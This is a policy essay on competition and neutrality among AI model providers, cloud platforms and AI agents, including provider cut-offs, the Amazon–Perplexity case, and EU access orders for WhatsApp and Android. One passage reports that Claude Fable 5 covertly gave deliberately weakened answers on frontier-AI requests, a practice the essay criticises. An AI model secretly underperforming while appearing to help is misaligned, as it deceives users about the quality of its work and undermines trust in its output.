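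It is hard to say how common lock-in is. Ramp's figures suggest that many firms are not tied to a single provider. Of its customers, 56.8 percent pay for any AI, and the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent. At least 28.6 percent, or about half of those who pay for AI, must therefore pay both. But a firm that uses Anthropic's model for coding and OpenAI's for office work would still struggle to move either job.

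Few companies have tuned a model. The share of AI developers who do so rose from 6 to 10 percent in a year, and 91 percent of them rely on outside partners, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). A company that tunes an open-weight model keeps the result and can move it to another host. The coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open model this way. A model tuned through a closed provider's API normally stays on that provider's computers.

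### Cloud computing

Amazon had 26 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent, Google 16 percent, and Oracle and Alibaba 4 percent each, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The market scores about 1,350 on the concentration index, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But these figures cover all cloud services, and the market for the advanced chips that run AI models could look different.

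The three leaders' combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent over two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). By late 2026 it was back to 61 percent, even though Google had gained three points. Newcomers had taken some of the growth. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in 2026, had 3 percent, and Anthropic and the specialist CoreWeave had 2 percent each. SpaceX and Anthropic are also model providers, so the new competition in computing power comes partly from firms that sell agents. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

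Existing customers find it harder to benefit from competition among cloud providers. Sitaraman and Narechania point to multiyear contracts and to egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. Staff who have learned one provider's systems would also need retraining. In VentureBeat's survey, 63 percent of organizations planned to adopt a new computing platform within a year, but that includes those adding a second provider without leaving the first.

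The chip market is much more concentrated than the cloud market. In 2023 Sitaraman and Narechania put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Google now competes with Nvidia by designing its own chips. Goldstein and Salib concede that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models, and they are right about chips but, based on the latest market shares, wrong about the cloud.

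### Phones and other consumer platforms

Google's Android runs on roughly seven in ten of the world's smartphones. Apple's iPhones make up nearly all the rest, and more than half of smartphones in the United States. No third system has come close for a decade. Microsoft had the money to compete but failed, and in 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion on the phone business it had bought from Nokia. Developers did not want to write apps for a phone with few users, and the lack of apps kept users away. This network effect is much stronger than the one that Goldstein and Salib dispute in AI models.

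Half of Ramp's AI customers pay two model providers, but hardly anyone carries two phones, so a company with a booking agent can reach an iPhone owner on the move only through Apple's system, however hard Apple and Google compete to sell phones. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, and it is the clearest case of Sitaraman's functional monopoly. Apple would control access to its own users even if it had only a fifth of the market. Users are also unlikely to restrain Apple by switching, because people who change phones may have to buy their apps again and give up accessories that no longer work. Few would do that because one booking agent was unavailable.

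Airlines and marketplaces can have the same power over a narrower group. United competes with several airlines for new customers, but only United can change a ticket it has already sold. The US Justice Department said in its 2024 lawsuit against Visa that the company handled more than 60 percent of American debit card transactions. A shop that wants to accept most customers' cards needs Visa.

AI assistants could become platforms of this kind themselves. ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so hotels and airlines have good reason to make sure it can find them. For now, people can install several assistants and switch freely between them, so no single assistant is the only route to its users. Switching would become harder if an assistant held a user's saved cards, travel preferences and years of past requests, and no other assistant could import them.

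## Should a model provider have to serve agents that compete with its own?

A provider that sells its model to the public should probably have to sell it to competing agents on the same terms, as long as it can still drop customers who break reasonable rules. Current contracts tend to restrict competitors instead. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to "build a competing product or service", as Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out. Anthropic now sells coding, legal and financial tools, so it could enforce that term against much of its customer base. Google and OpenAI have narrower terms, which forbid customers to develop competing models.

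### Four disputes

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, a coding agent with revenue of about $100 million a year, for $3 billion. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) recount in *AI Neutrality* that less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to Claude models within five days. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

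Anthropic had a second motive, because it was building up its own coding agent, Claude Code. But later events support Kaplan's explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf was offering Claude models again, although it still competed with Claude Code. The cut-off still hurt Windsurf, because some frustrated users had already left for other coding tools.

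The next dispute was over subscriptions to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells for a flat monthly fee. Some outside tools had been running on their users' subscriptions instead of paying for each call through the API, and in January 2026 Anthropic blocked them. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic said the tools posed as Claude Code and caused faults it could not diagnose. That month Anthropic also stopped Elon Musk's AI company xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Cursor was Anthropic's customer and xAI was Cursor's, so Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic blocked another company's customer.

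SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, then bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and not provide future models such as Astra. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

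The fear of copying was reasonable because Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released a model together in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). But OpenAI would have let programmers keep using its models inside Cursor by paying for their own API accounts, and the answers would still have appeared there. OpenAI also stood to gain customers for its own coding agent, Codex, as the consultancy IDC noted in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

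The cut-off never happened because OpenAI extended the deadline when it came, and the two companies signed a new agreement on December 2. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains Astra, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models' outputs.

Cursor was in a much better position than Windsurf to reach such a deal. Its contract gave it 76 days' notice, and it could fall back on its own model, built on a Chinese open-weight one. Kilo, a company that makes a coding tool, says that Windsurf had to offer Google's model at a discount to keep its users. The law gave neither company much protection. The Next Web points out that even the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect only customers who leave a provider, not those whom a provider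 drops.

The last dispute was over a restriction that did not single out a particular customer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a restriction on helping people develop frontier AI models. If someone asked for help with, for example, the software that spreads training across many chips, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

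Anthropic's reason was safety. It said in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might not match their models. After a day of protest, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and ended the secrecy, but kept the restriction. From then on, Fable's apps handed such requests to a weaker model and told the user, while the API refused them and gave a reason.

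Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, made the best criticism of the restriction. He argued that Anthropic could still use its top model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and only Anthropic's competitors would slow down. Anthropic could answer that it trusts its own safeguards more than theirs, but outsiders have no easy way to check that. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead defends Anthropic by arguing that not wanting to help a competitor is a legitimate reason by itself, and that the only serious mistake was hiding it.

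### Discrimination that leaves the price list alone

None of these disputes involved a change in list prices. A provider can keep its prices the same and still run its own agent's requests first. It can also cap calls per minute, which hurts a fast-growing rival most, or withhold its newest model, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra while still selling Cursor the older ones. And when a model has to choose an outside service, such as a hotel booking site, the provider can steer it towards a partner or one of its own products.

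Small delays add up because an agent calls the model many times. Suppose a booking takes 20 calls, one after another, and each takes 3 seconds. The provider's own agent waits 60 seconds. If the provider adds 1.5 seconds to each of a rival's calls, the rival's agent waits 90 seconds. A traveller who tries both agents will notice the extra 30 seconds, but the rival's engineers will see 4.5-second calls and may well blame busy servers.

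An owner may prefer this to refusing outright. Besanson and Celani cite research predicting that a platform can do best by keeping rivals "living but not thriving", because it still offers a wide choice of products while its own product faces weaker competition.

A flat subscription can also put rivals at a disadvantage, even if the provider charges every API customer the same. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Suppose the average user of a coding agent uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a month, which costs $200 at list price, and the provider sells its own agent for $100 a month. A rival that pays list price and matches that subscription loses $100 a month on the average user, while the provider pays only its own computing costs.

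| Per user, per month | Provider's own agent | Rival's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription price | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of using the model | $80 in computing | $200 in API charges |
| Left over | $20 | −$100 |

A model provider can charge a rival so much for model access, relative to the price of its own agent, that the rival can't match that price however good its software is. This is a margin squeeze, and after *linkLine* American antitrust law would probably not help the rival.

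This explains why an outside tool would want to use the subscription instead, and why Anthropic would object. A flat fee only works if most people use much less than the heaviest users. A tool that runs all night could use ten times the average, which would cost the provider $800 in computing for a $100 fee. But a customer who ran Claude Code all night would cost just as much. If cost is the problem, the provider could cap each subscriber's monthly usage and let them choose the tool. The technical complaint is harder to resolve this way, because a provider can't easily fix faults in software it didn't write.

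### Two proposals for neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan's January 2026 report supplies sample text for the neutrality rule that Ramzanali asked Congress to consider. They took its core from the Communications Act's ban on unjust or unreasonable discrimination. The text covers price, speed, quality, usage limits and access to model versions, and it counts a provider's own products as customers. A provider could not favour affiliates when computing power is short, force customers to buy unrelated products along with the model, charge them for switching to another model, or use an app's private business data to compete with that app. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and on quality.

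The rule doesn't cap prices, and a provider could still charge more for faster service. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that discrimination would be unlawful only among customers who buy the same level of service.

Besanson and Celani's proposal, Neutral Inference, covers fewer companies and goes into more detail about measurement. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The proposal would require a provider to give its own products no materially better service than it gives similar customers, to record which tools its model chose and whether commercial deals affected the choice, and to offer fair and nondiscriminatory terms with a quick way to settle disputes.

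| | *AI Neutrality* | Neutral Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers a foundation model, and whoever controls them | Only providers that many products depend on, whose models stay ahead of close substitutes, and whose own products compete with their customers' |
| Who counts as similarly situated | The sample text has no definition, but the authors have in mind customers who buy the same level of service | Customers in the same region, on the same contract level, with similar requests at similar times |
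| Grounds for different treatment | Foreign adversaries, sanctioned or blacklisted entities, legal orders, fraud and security threats | Documented differences in cost or risk |
| How to check | Published policies, with the choice of enforcer left to Congress | Regular audits, routing records, quick interim orders, and fines tied to revenue from inference |

The sample law defines a foundation model too broadly, as a component that uses statistical or similar techniques to produce outputs from inputs, so the law would cover a two-person company selling a spam filter. Read literally, its security exception only excuses a provider from having to protect against fraud and attacks, but the drafters surely meant to let a provider refuse service for those reasons.

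Neutral Inference may have the opposite problem and cover nobody. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take almost all business spending on model access, but Brookings noted in March 2026 that all three had made similar leaps in coding. If their models stay that close, none of them will have a lasting lead over its substitutes, so any of them could cut off another company like Windsurf without breaking the rule. It might be better to base the rule on how many of a provider's customers would face a long and costly move to a rival, whether or not the rival's model is as good.

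The audit is the most useful part of the Neutral Inference proposal. An auditor would send test requests over time, compare the results with those of similar requests from the provider's own agent, and flag lasting gaps that the provider can't justify. Besanson and Celani suggest a threshold of 15 percent over seven days for both refusal rates and the slowest responses. The auditor would not need users' private data or the model's weights.

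But the suggested 15 percent threshold would miss the delay in the booking example. Suppose that 95 percent of normal calls finish within 12 seconds. Adding 1.5 seconds raises that figure to 13.5 seconds, a gap of only 12.5 percent. The typical call, however, takes 50 percent longer, 4.5 seconds instead of 3. Besanson and Celani also list the typical call among the things to measure, so a regulator could apply the threshold there too.

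Speed tests would not have caught Fable's hidden restriction either, because the weakened answers could have arrived at normal speed. Random quality checks would not have worked well, since if 0.03 percent of requests are affected, a sample of 10,000 would include only about three. The public learned of the restriction because Anthropic wrote it down, so Ramzanali and Rajan's publication rule would do more good here than an audit. Their rule might even forbid the restriction, since Anthropic would let its own researchers use the model for work that it denies to others. Neutral Inference might allow the restriction if Anthropic could document the risk.

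Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Brookings thought in March 2026 that Congress was unlikely to act in the political climate of the time. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes access rules on designated large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that the European Commission decided not to extend the act to generative AI services.

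### What opponents would say

Opponents could argue that a neutrality rule would reduce investment in new models. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10 percent return on a projected $5 trillion of spending. It also reports attorney Mihir Kshirsagar's view that providers need revenue from their own applications because selling access to models may become a low-margin business.

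A neutrality rule would let providers keep selling applications, but it would still cost them money. In the subscription example, the provider earns $120 on a customer who pays $200 through the API, but $20 on a subscriber. To treat rivals equally, it would have to cut the API price and lose some of the margin that pays for training, or raise the subscription price and lose some subscribers. Regulators would have to weigh that loss against the investment that start-ups will not make if their supplier can shut them down within a week.

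Anthropic's original explanation for cutting off Windsurf was a shortage of capacity. A real shortage explains why a provider has to turn away some requests, but not why they should be a competitor's. Suppose a provider can handle 100 units of requests, of which its own agent uses 60 and outside agents use 40, and an outage cuts capacity to 80. If the provider serves its own agent first, outside agents fall to 20 units and lose half their service. If everyone takes a 20 percent cut, the provider's agent gets 48 units and the others get 32. The provider's own customers would be unhappy with an equal cut, but much less unhappy than the outside agents' customers would be if the provider served its own agent first. An equal cut would also give the provider a stronger reason to build more capacity.

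The best reason to refuse a competitor is the risk that it will copy the model. A company that sells a coding tool sees a huge number of a model's answers in the normal course of business, so a provider may not be able to tell when somebody is collecting them to train another model. A rule should therefore let a provider drop a customer after a documented breach, including a breach by a company under the same owner. On that test OpenAI had a fair case against SpaceX, though its complaint was about Musk's other companies, not Cursor. Anthropic made no such case against Windsurf in public. The December agreement suggests that providers can often deal with copying through contract terms and technical protections, without refusing service.

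Some opponents will say that a company should be free to choose its customers, and Kaplan's remark about OpenAI draws on that intuition. Few people would expect a carmaker to supply engines to its main competitor. The argument is weaker for a company that already holds itself out to the public and is making exceptions. But a strict rule could lead a provider to keep its best model for its own agent and sell only older ones to everyone else. Ramzanali and Rajan's ban on discrimination over model versions could be read to forbid this, which would amount to ordering a company to release a model. That would be hard to defend when the company is holding the model back because it is dangerous. A workable compromise is to apply the duty only to models that the provider has already put on general sale.

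Another objection is that competition already solves the problem. Brookings accepts that a refusal may not shut out a developer that can switch to another provider or a cheap Chinese open-weight model, and Windsurf survived its cut-off. But a locked-in developer can't easily switch, and Brookings worries that all three leading providers could enforce their exclusionary terms at once as they enter the same markets. Competition also doesn't protect developers from delays they can't detect.

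The hardest practical question is how to define equal service. The provider's agent may be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same building as the model or reusing work from earlier requests, and Besanson and Celani accept that an audit has to separate these advantages from deliberate delays. The kind of comparison the FCC used in Computer III keeps this manageable, because the regulator only has to make the provider explain why it treated two similar requests differently. The provider could keep an advantage that comes from good engineering, but would have to offer rivals the same one where reasonable, such as space in the same data center at the same price. Small providers could be exempt, since they have few dependent customers and audits would burden them most.

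## May a platform shut out the AI agents its users choose?

In the United States, a platform may usually shut out an AI agent, even one that a customer has sent. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the AI company Perplexity, finding that it had probably not broken an anti-hacking law, but the court did not say that Amazon had to let Perplexity's agent in. The EU has gone further. In the summer of 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit competing AI assistants to WhatsApp, and told Google to give them the same access to Android phones that its own assistant, Gemini, has.

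Unlike the quarrel between Anthropic and Windsurf, these disputes involve a customer who already has an account with the platform and has picked the agent. A refusal therefore overrides the customer's choice as well as the agent company's.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, runs on the user's own computer and works like any other browser, apart from an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find batteries for under $15, it takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as where to click (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The browser then clicks and requests the next page from Amazon.

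Amazon's computers therefore communicate only with the user's browser. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's servers sent Amazon no direct requests. The Assistant also cannot log in to an account by itself, and it needs the user's separate approval to buy anything.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to each website with a line of text. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon put up a technical barrier anyway on August 19, 2025. Its complaint alleges that Perplexity got around the barrier within 24 hours with a software update, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI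 agent access to marketplace*. In October, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of refusing "to operate transparently" in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together, and Facebook users had willingly shared their login details with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, still let Facebook revoke the company's access, so Power Ventures broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

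On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of Amazon accounts, though she thought the case was close. The shoppers' permission did not help Perplexity because Amazon had not given its own, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

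### Who "accesses" Amazon?

On August 4 three Ninth Circuit judges threw the order out. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, so they asked who was doing the accessing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lays out their reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers directly.
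2. Perplexity does not enter them through the Assistant either, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not the same as gaining entry.
3. The Assistant cannot be the one that enters, because it is a tool and "whoever" means a person or a company.
4. That leaves the user, who enters with the Assistant's help.

Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The hacking law is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, and the judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking it, customers who helped by switching on the Assistant might be criminals too. Courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

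They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had discussed authorization and only assumed access. They found Comet closer to the browser extension in a later case, *BrandTotal*. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant clicks as well as reads, so it does more than the extension did, but in both cases the company's servers never contacted the platform's.

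This account of the technology came largely from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others. EFF has since said the ruling was right both legally and technically, because users operate the tool. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers are hardly passive when they choose each step. That seems fair, since a shopper who asks for batteries does not choose which of forty listings to open.

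The ruling is also fragile because it depends on where the software runs. Meta's agent Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and OpenAI's dots have cloud computers too. When such an agent opens a page on Amazon, the request comes from the agent company's computers, much as it did in *Power Ventures*. Meta might therefore lose where Perplexity won, even if the user gives the same instruction and gets the same product. Wilson Sonsini already advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Following that advice does little for privacy, because Comet sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity wherever the browser runs.

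Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then went back to Judge Chesney.

### What Amazon can still do

A defence against a hacking claim does not give AI agents a right of access to a platform, and nothing the Ninth Circuit said prevents Amazon from blocking them. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

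A platform can win on a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public web pages was not access without authorization. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

Amazon's terms bind its customers most clearly, which makes them awkward to enforce. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the ruling, but Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog, asks in a comment where it leaves Perplexity's users. If the user is the one entering Amazon's computers, then the user is also breaking Amazon's rules, and Amazon could close the account or even sue. Few retailers want to sue their customers, but United's November contract terms allow a milder step, cancelling a ticket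 that an agent bought. The ruling would not help that passenger, because United relies on its contract.

Goldman sees risks on both sides. If websites can freely impose contractual barriers, ordinary people may break rules they have never read. But Amazon made its wishes clear, and server owners need some power to exclude visitors because some are hostile.

Other claims remain open. Trespass to chattels, an old tort about interfering with someone's property, can apply to burdening a company's servers. Federal copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, and Amazon could cite the alleged 24-hour workaround if it brought such a claim.

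Amazon's quickest remedy is to block AI agents itself, without going to court. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, and users who sent the agent to shop there were told that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the Ninth Circuit. If Amazon proves this, it could weaken the August ruling, which rested on the facts then before the court.

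Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits some agents better than others. A delivery app makes a business of listing restaurants, sets its own fees and decides which restaurants customers see first. Muse does something similar when it recommends the flight service Duffel to travellers. When Comet clicks through Amazon for a customer who has already chosen Amazon, it is more like someone picking up dinner for a friend, whom restaurants don't usually turn away.

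The agent companies have little basis for a claim under American competition law, because Amazon has never opened its store to outside agents and then closed it to them.

### WhatsApp

Meta's position in Europe was weaker than Amazon's because Meta had previously allowed outside AI assistants on its platform. Companies exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. Before October 2025 the API's terms did not limit AI assistants, so a person could chat with an outside assistant in WhatsApp as with any other contact. On October 15, 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the API, which left its own, Meta AI, as the only one in WhatsApp. An airline could presumably still run a bot that answered questions about its own flights, so the ban affected the products that compete with Meta AI.

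The European Commission opened an investigation in December and warned in February that it might act before the investigation ended. On March 4, 2026, Meta let the assistants back in for a fee. The Commission preliminarily concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. That is plausible for a service that sends many messages and earns little from each. At a hypothetical 5 cents a message, a company whose assistant sends a user 100 messages a month would owe Meta $5 for that user. If it earned $1 a month from the average user, it would lose $4. A hotel that sends one booking confirmation would owe 5 cents.

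On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15. The order lasts until the end of the investigation, which has no deadline (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

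The legal basis was the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. The Commission found that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. Steptoe stresses that withdrawing access is easier to treat as an abuse than refusing it from the start, when a competitor normally has to show that it cannot do without the facility. The *Android Auto* judgment has weakened that requirement for platforms built for third parties to use, but it is still easier to make a case against a firm that has already let competitors in.

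Meta is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, meaning a large platform that the EU has designated as subject to the act's duties, but Steptoe explains that none of those duties fitted the case. The act requires WhatsApp to open up to other messaging services, but not to AI assistants on its business interface. A fixed list of duties is quick to enforce when it covers the problem. This one didn't, so the Commission had to make a case for dominance, abuse and urgent harm instead.

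Meta objected that chatbots strain an interface it built for businesses to serve their customers, and that people can reach other assistants through app stores and websites. It also said it would challenge the order before the EU's General Court, where Steptoe expects it to dispute the urgency and the risk of irreparable harm.

Meta is partly right that AI assistants can reach users by other routes. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people mostly through its own app and website, and hardly needs WhatsApp. A small European assistant that few people have installed needs it much more, and the Commission was mainly concerned with newcomers. The strain on Meta's systems is a reason to limit everybody's traffic or to charge what the traffic costs, but not to exclude every assistant except Meta's own. However, the Commission's remedy of free access makes Meta pay for its competitors' traffic.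 Since the remedy could last years, a fee that covered only that expense would have been easier to defend.

### Android

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give developers free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that Android controls. The act has no details on what this involves for an AI assistant, so the European Commission began proceedings in January 2026 to specify them, and issued its decision on July 16.

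About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of the features a capable assistant needs are available almost exclusively to Gemini. The Commission's decision covers eleven of these features.

| What the assistant can do | Android feature | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Start up | Long press on the home button | No |
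| | Always-on listening for a wake word | No |
| Understand the situation | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Context-aware suggestions | Yes |
| | Live input from microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Act | Carrying out tasks that other apps offer | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Yes |
| | Changing system settings | Yes |
| Use the phone's resources | Google's models that run on the phone | No |
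| | The assistant's own models on the phone | No |
| | Running in the background | No |

Screen automation matters most for agents. The assistant opens another app in a separate virtual window and uses it as a person would, while the user does something else. With it, the customer in Chicago from the earlier example could ask the small company's agent to book a flight to Denver, and the agent would book it in the airline's app and add it to the calendar. Only Gemini can currently do this on most Android phones.

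Google has to open all eleven features free of charge, and outside assistants must work as well as its own. It cannot require users to click through extra settings or make an outside assistant their default before that assistant can use the features. When Gemini gets a new function within one of these features, outside assistants must get it at the same time. The duty also covers Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google may not shift the work of complying to those manufacturers. Google must comply by August 1, 2027, but has until August 1, 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

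Like the FCC's Computer III rules, this duty is judged by comparing the access Google gives itself with the access it gives others, and it does not specify how Android should work internally.

But it binds only Google. Google must make some of its own apps available to outside assistants, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, while other companies choose which tasks, if any, an assistant can carry out directly in their apps. Screen automation gets around this by imitating a user, but an airline's contract could still forbid it. The airline could then have the right to cancel a European passenger's ticket because an outside agent bought it, even if the passenger's phone fully supports that agent.

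### Google's part in certifying its rivals

Outside assistants could misuse the five most sensitive features, so in exceptional circumstances Google may limit access to those features to companies that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. It must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and final terms by May 1, when applications open. Each assessment must finish within four weeks, so a company that applies on the first day could get its answer about two months before the features must be ready.

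The obvious criticism is that Google helps decide which of its rivals may compete with Gemini. It writes the terms, and the Commission says that independent third parties will certify apps "along with Google". The value of the scheme depends on whether both have to approve an app, which would give Google a veto. If the independent certifier's approval is enough, Google has little more than a right to comment.

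The decision provides some protection by requiring objective and nondiscriminatory criteria, barring Google from adding commercial requirements, and letting both the Commission and outside developers comment on the draft. These rules work well against a plainly unfair condition, such as a minimum number of users, but less well against one that looks neutral and happens to match how Google built Gemini. For example, a rule that an assistant must process certain data on the phone could sound like sensible privacy protection and still exclude a small company whose model runs only in a data center.

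The other weakness is delay. Four weeks is short, but a company that fails has to fix the fault and apply again. Three attempts with a month of work between them would take about five months, and Gemini would have the features the whole time. AT&T's rivals faced the same problem when they had to wait for lines.

The simplest improvement would be to let an independent certifier's approval stand unless Google shows evidence of a specific danger. Gemini should also have to pass the same tests, with the results published. If Gemini could not meet a standard, that standard would be hard to defend as strictly necessary. Google could reasonably object to the first change because users will blame Android, not the certifier, when an approved assistant drains someone's account. That is a good argument for letting Google suspend an app quickly in an emergency, but a weaker one for letting it decide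 which assistants to admit.

The list of sensitive features also has an odd gap. A company needs certification to change the screen's brightness through the system settings, but not to receive a live stream from the microphone and camera. Users must still consent to the stream, under the same conditions that apply to Google's own services.

### A right to delegate

Europe's measures each deal with one company. In the United States, a Senate bill called the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would apply to every platform with more than 50 million users. Those users would have a right to delegate tasks to an AI agent, and the platform would have to give the agent equivalent access, for which it could charge only cost-based fees. The bill would also place duties on the agents and provide for an appeal when a platform denies access. If the bill does not pass in the next few weeks, it will lapse when the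 current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a senator will have to introduce it again.

A statutory right to delegate would fill the gap that *Amazon v. Perplexity* left. Amazon could no longer rely on a contract term that bans every agent, because customers would have a right to send one. The cap on fees matters as much, because it would stop platforms from pricing agents out.

The threshold would sensibly leave out small businesses. A hotel with its own booking page doesn't threaten anyone's choice of agent and may not be able to afford an interface for machines. But the threshold means little without a rule for whom to count. An airline has far more passengers in a year than people who open its app in a given month, so the law might cover it if yearly passengers counted but not if only monthly app users did.

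"Equivalent access" also needs a standard of comparison. The Android decision compares outside assistants with Google's own, which works because Google has one. United sells no general-purpose agent, so the same comparison would not help its passengers. For such platforms, it is better to compare the agent's access with the customer's. If a logged-in customer can see a fare and buy it, the customer's agent should be able to as well.

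This resembles a common carrier's duty to serve, except that the right belongs to the platform's customer, and the agent company benefits only when a customer chooses it. The duty is easier to justify because the platform has already agreed to serve that customer. It is also narrower. Perplexity could not demand a copy of Amazon's whole catalogue for its own purposes, because no customer needs that to buy batteries.

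### Testing the principle against fraud, cost and advertising

A principle proposed in 2026 generalises this approach. Under it, people may do through an agent what they may do themselves (delegation), the agent must be open about what it is (transparency), and a platform may restrict agents only as far as a real problem requires (proportional restriction).

Users' freedom to delegate to AI agents and the agents' transparency depend on each other. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to identify the Assistant in order to block it, and Amazon's treatment of agents gives that argument some support. Under current American law, a platform can easily shut out an agent that identifies itself, so a sensible company doesn't disclose its agent, which gives Amazon a fair complaint about secrecy. A duty on agents to identify themselves would only make sense together with a duty on platforms to admit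 them.

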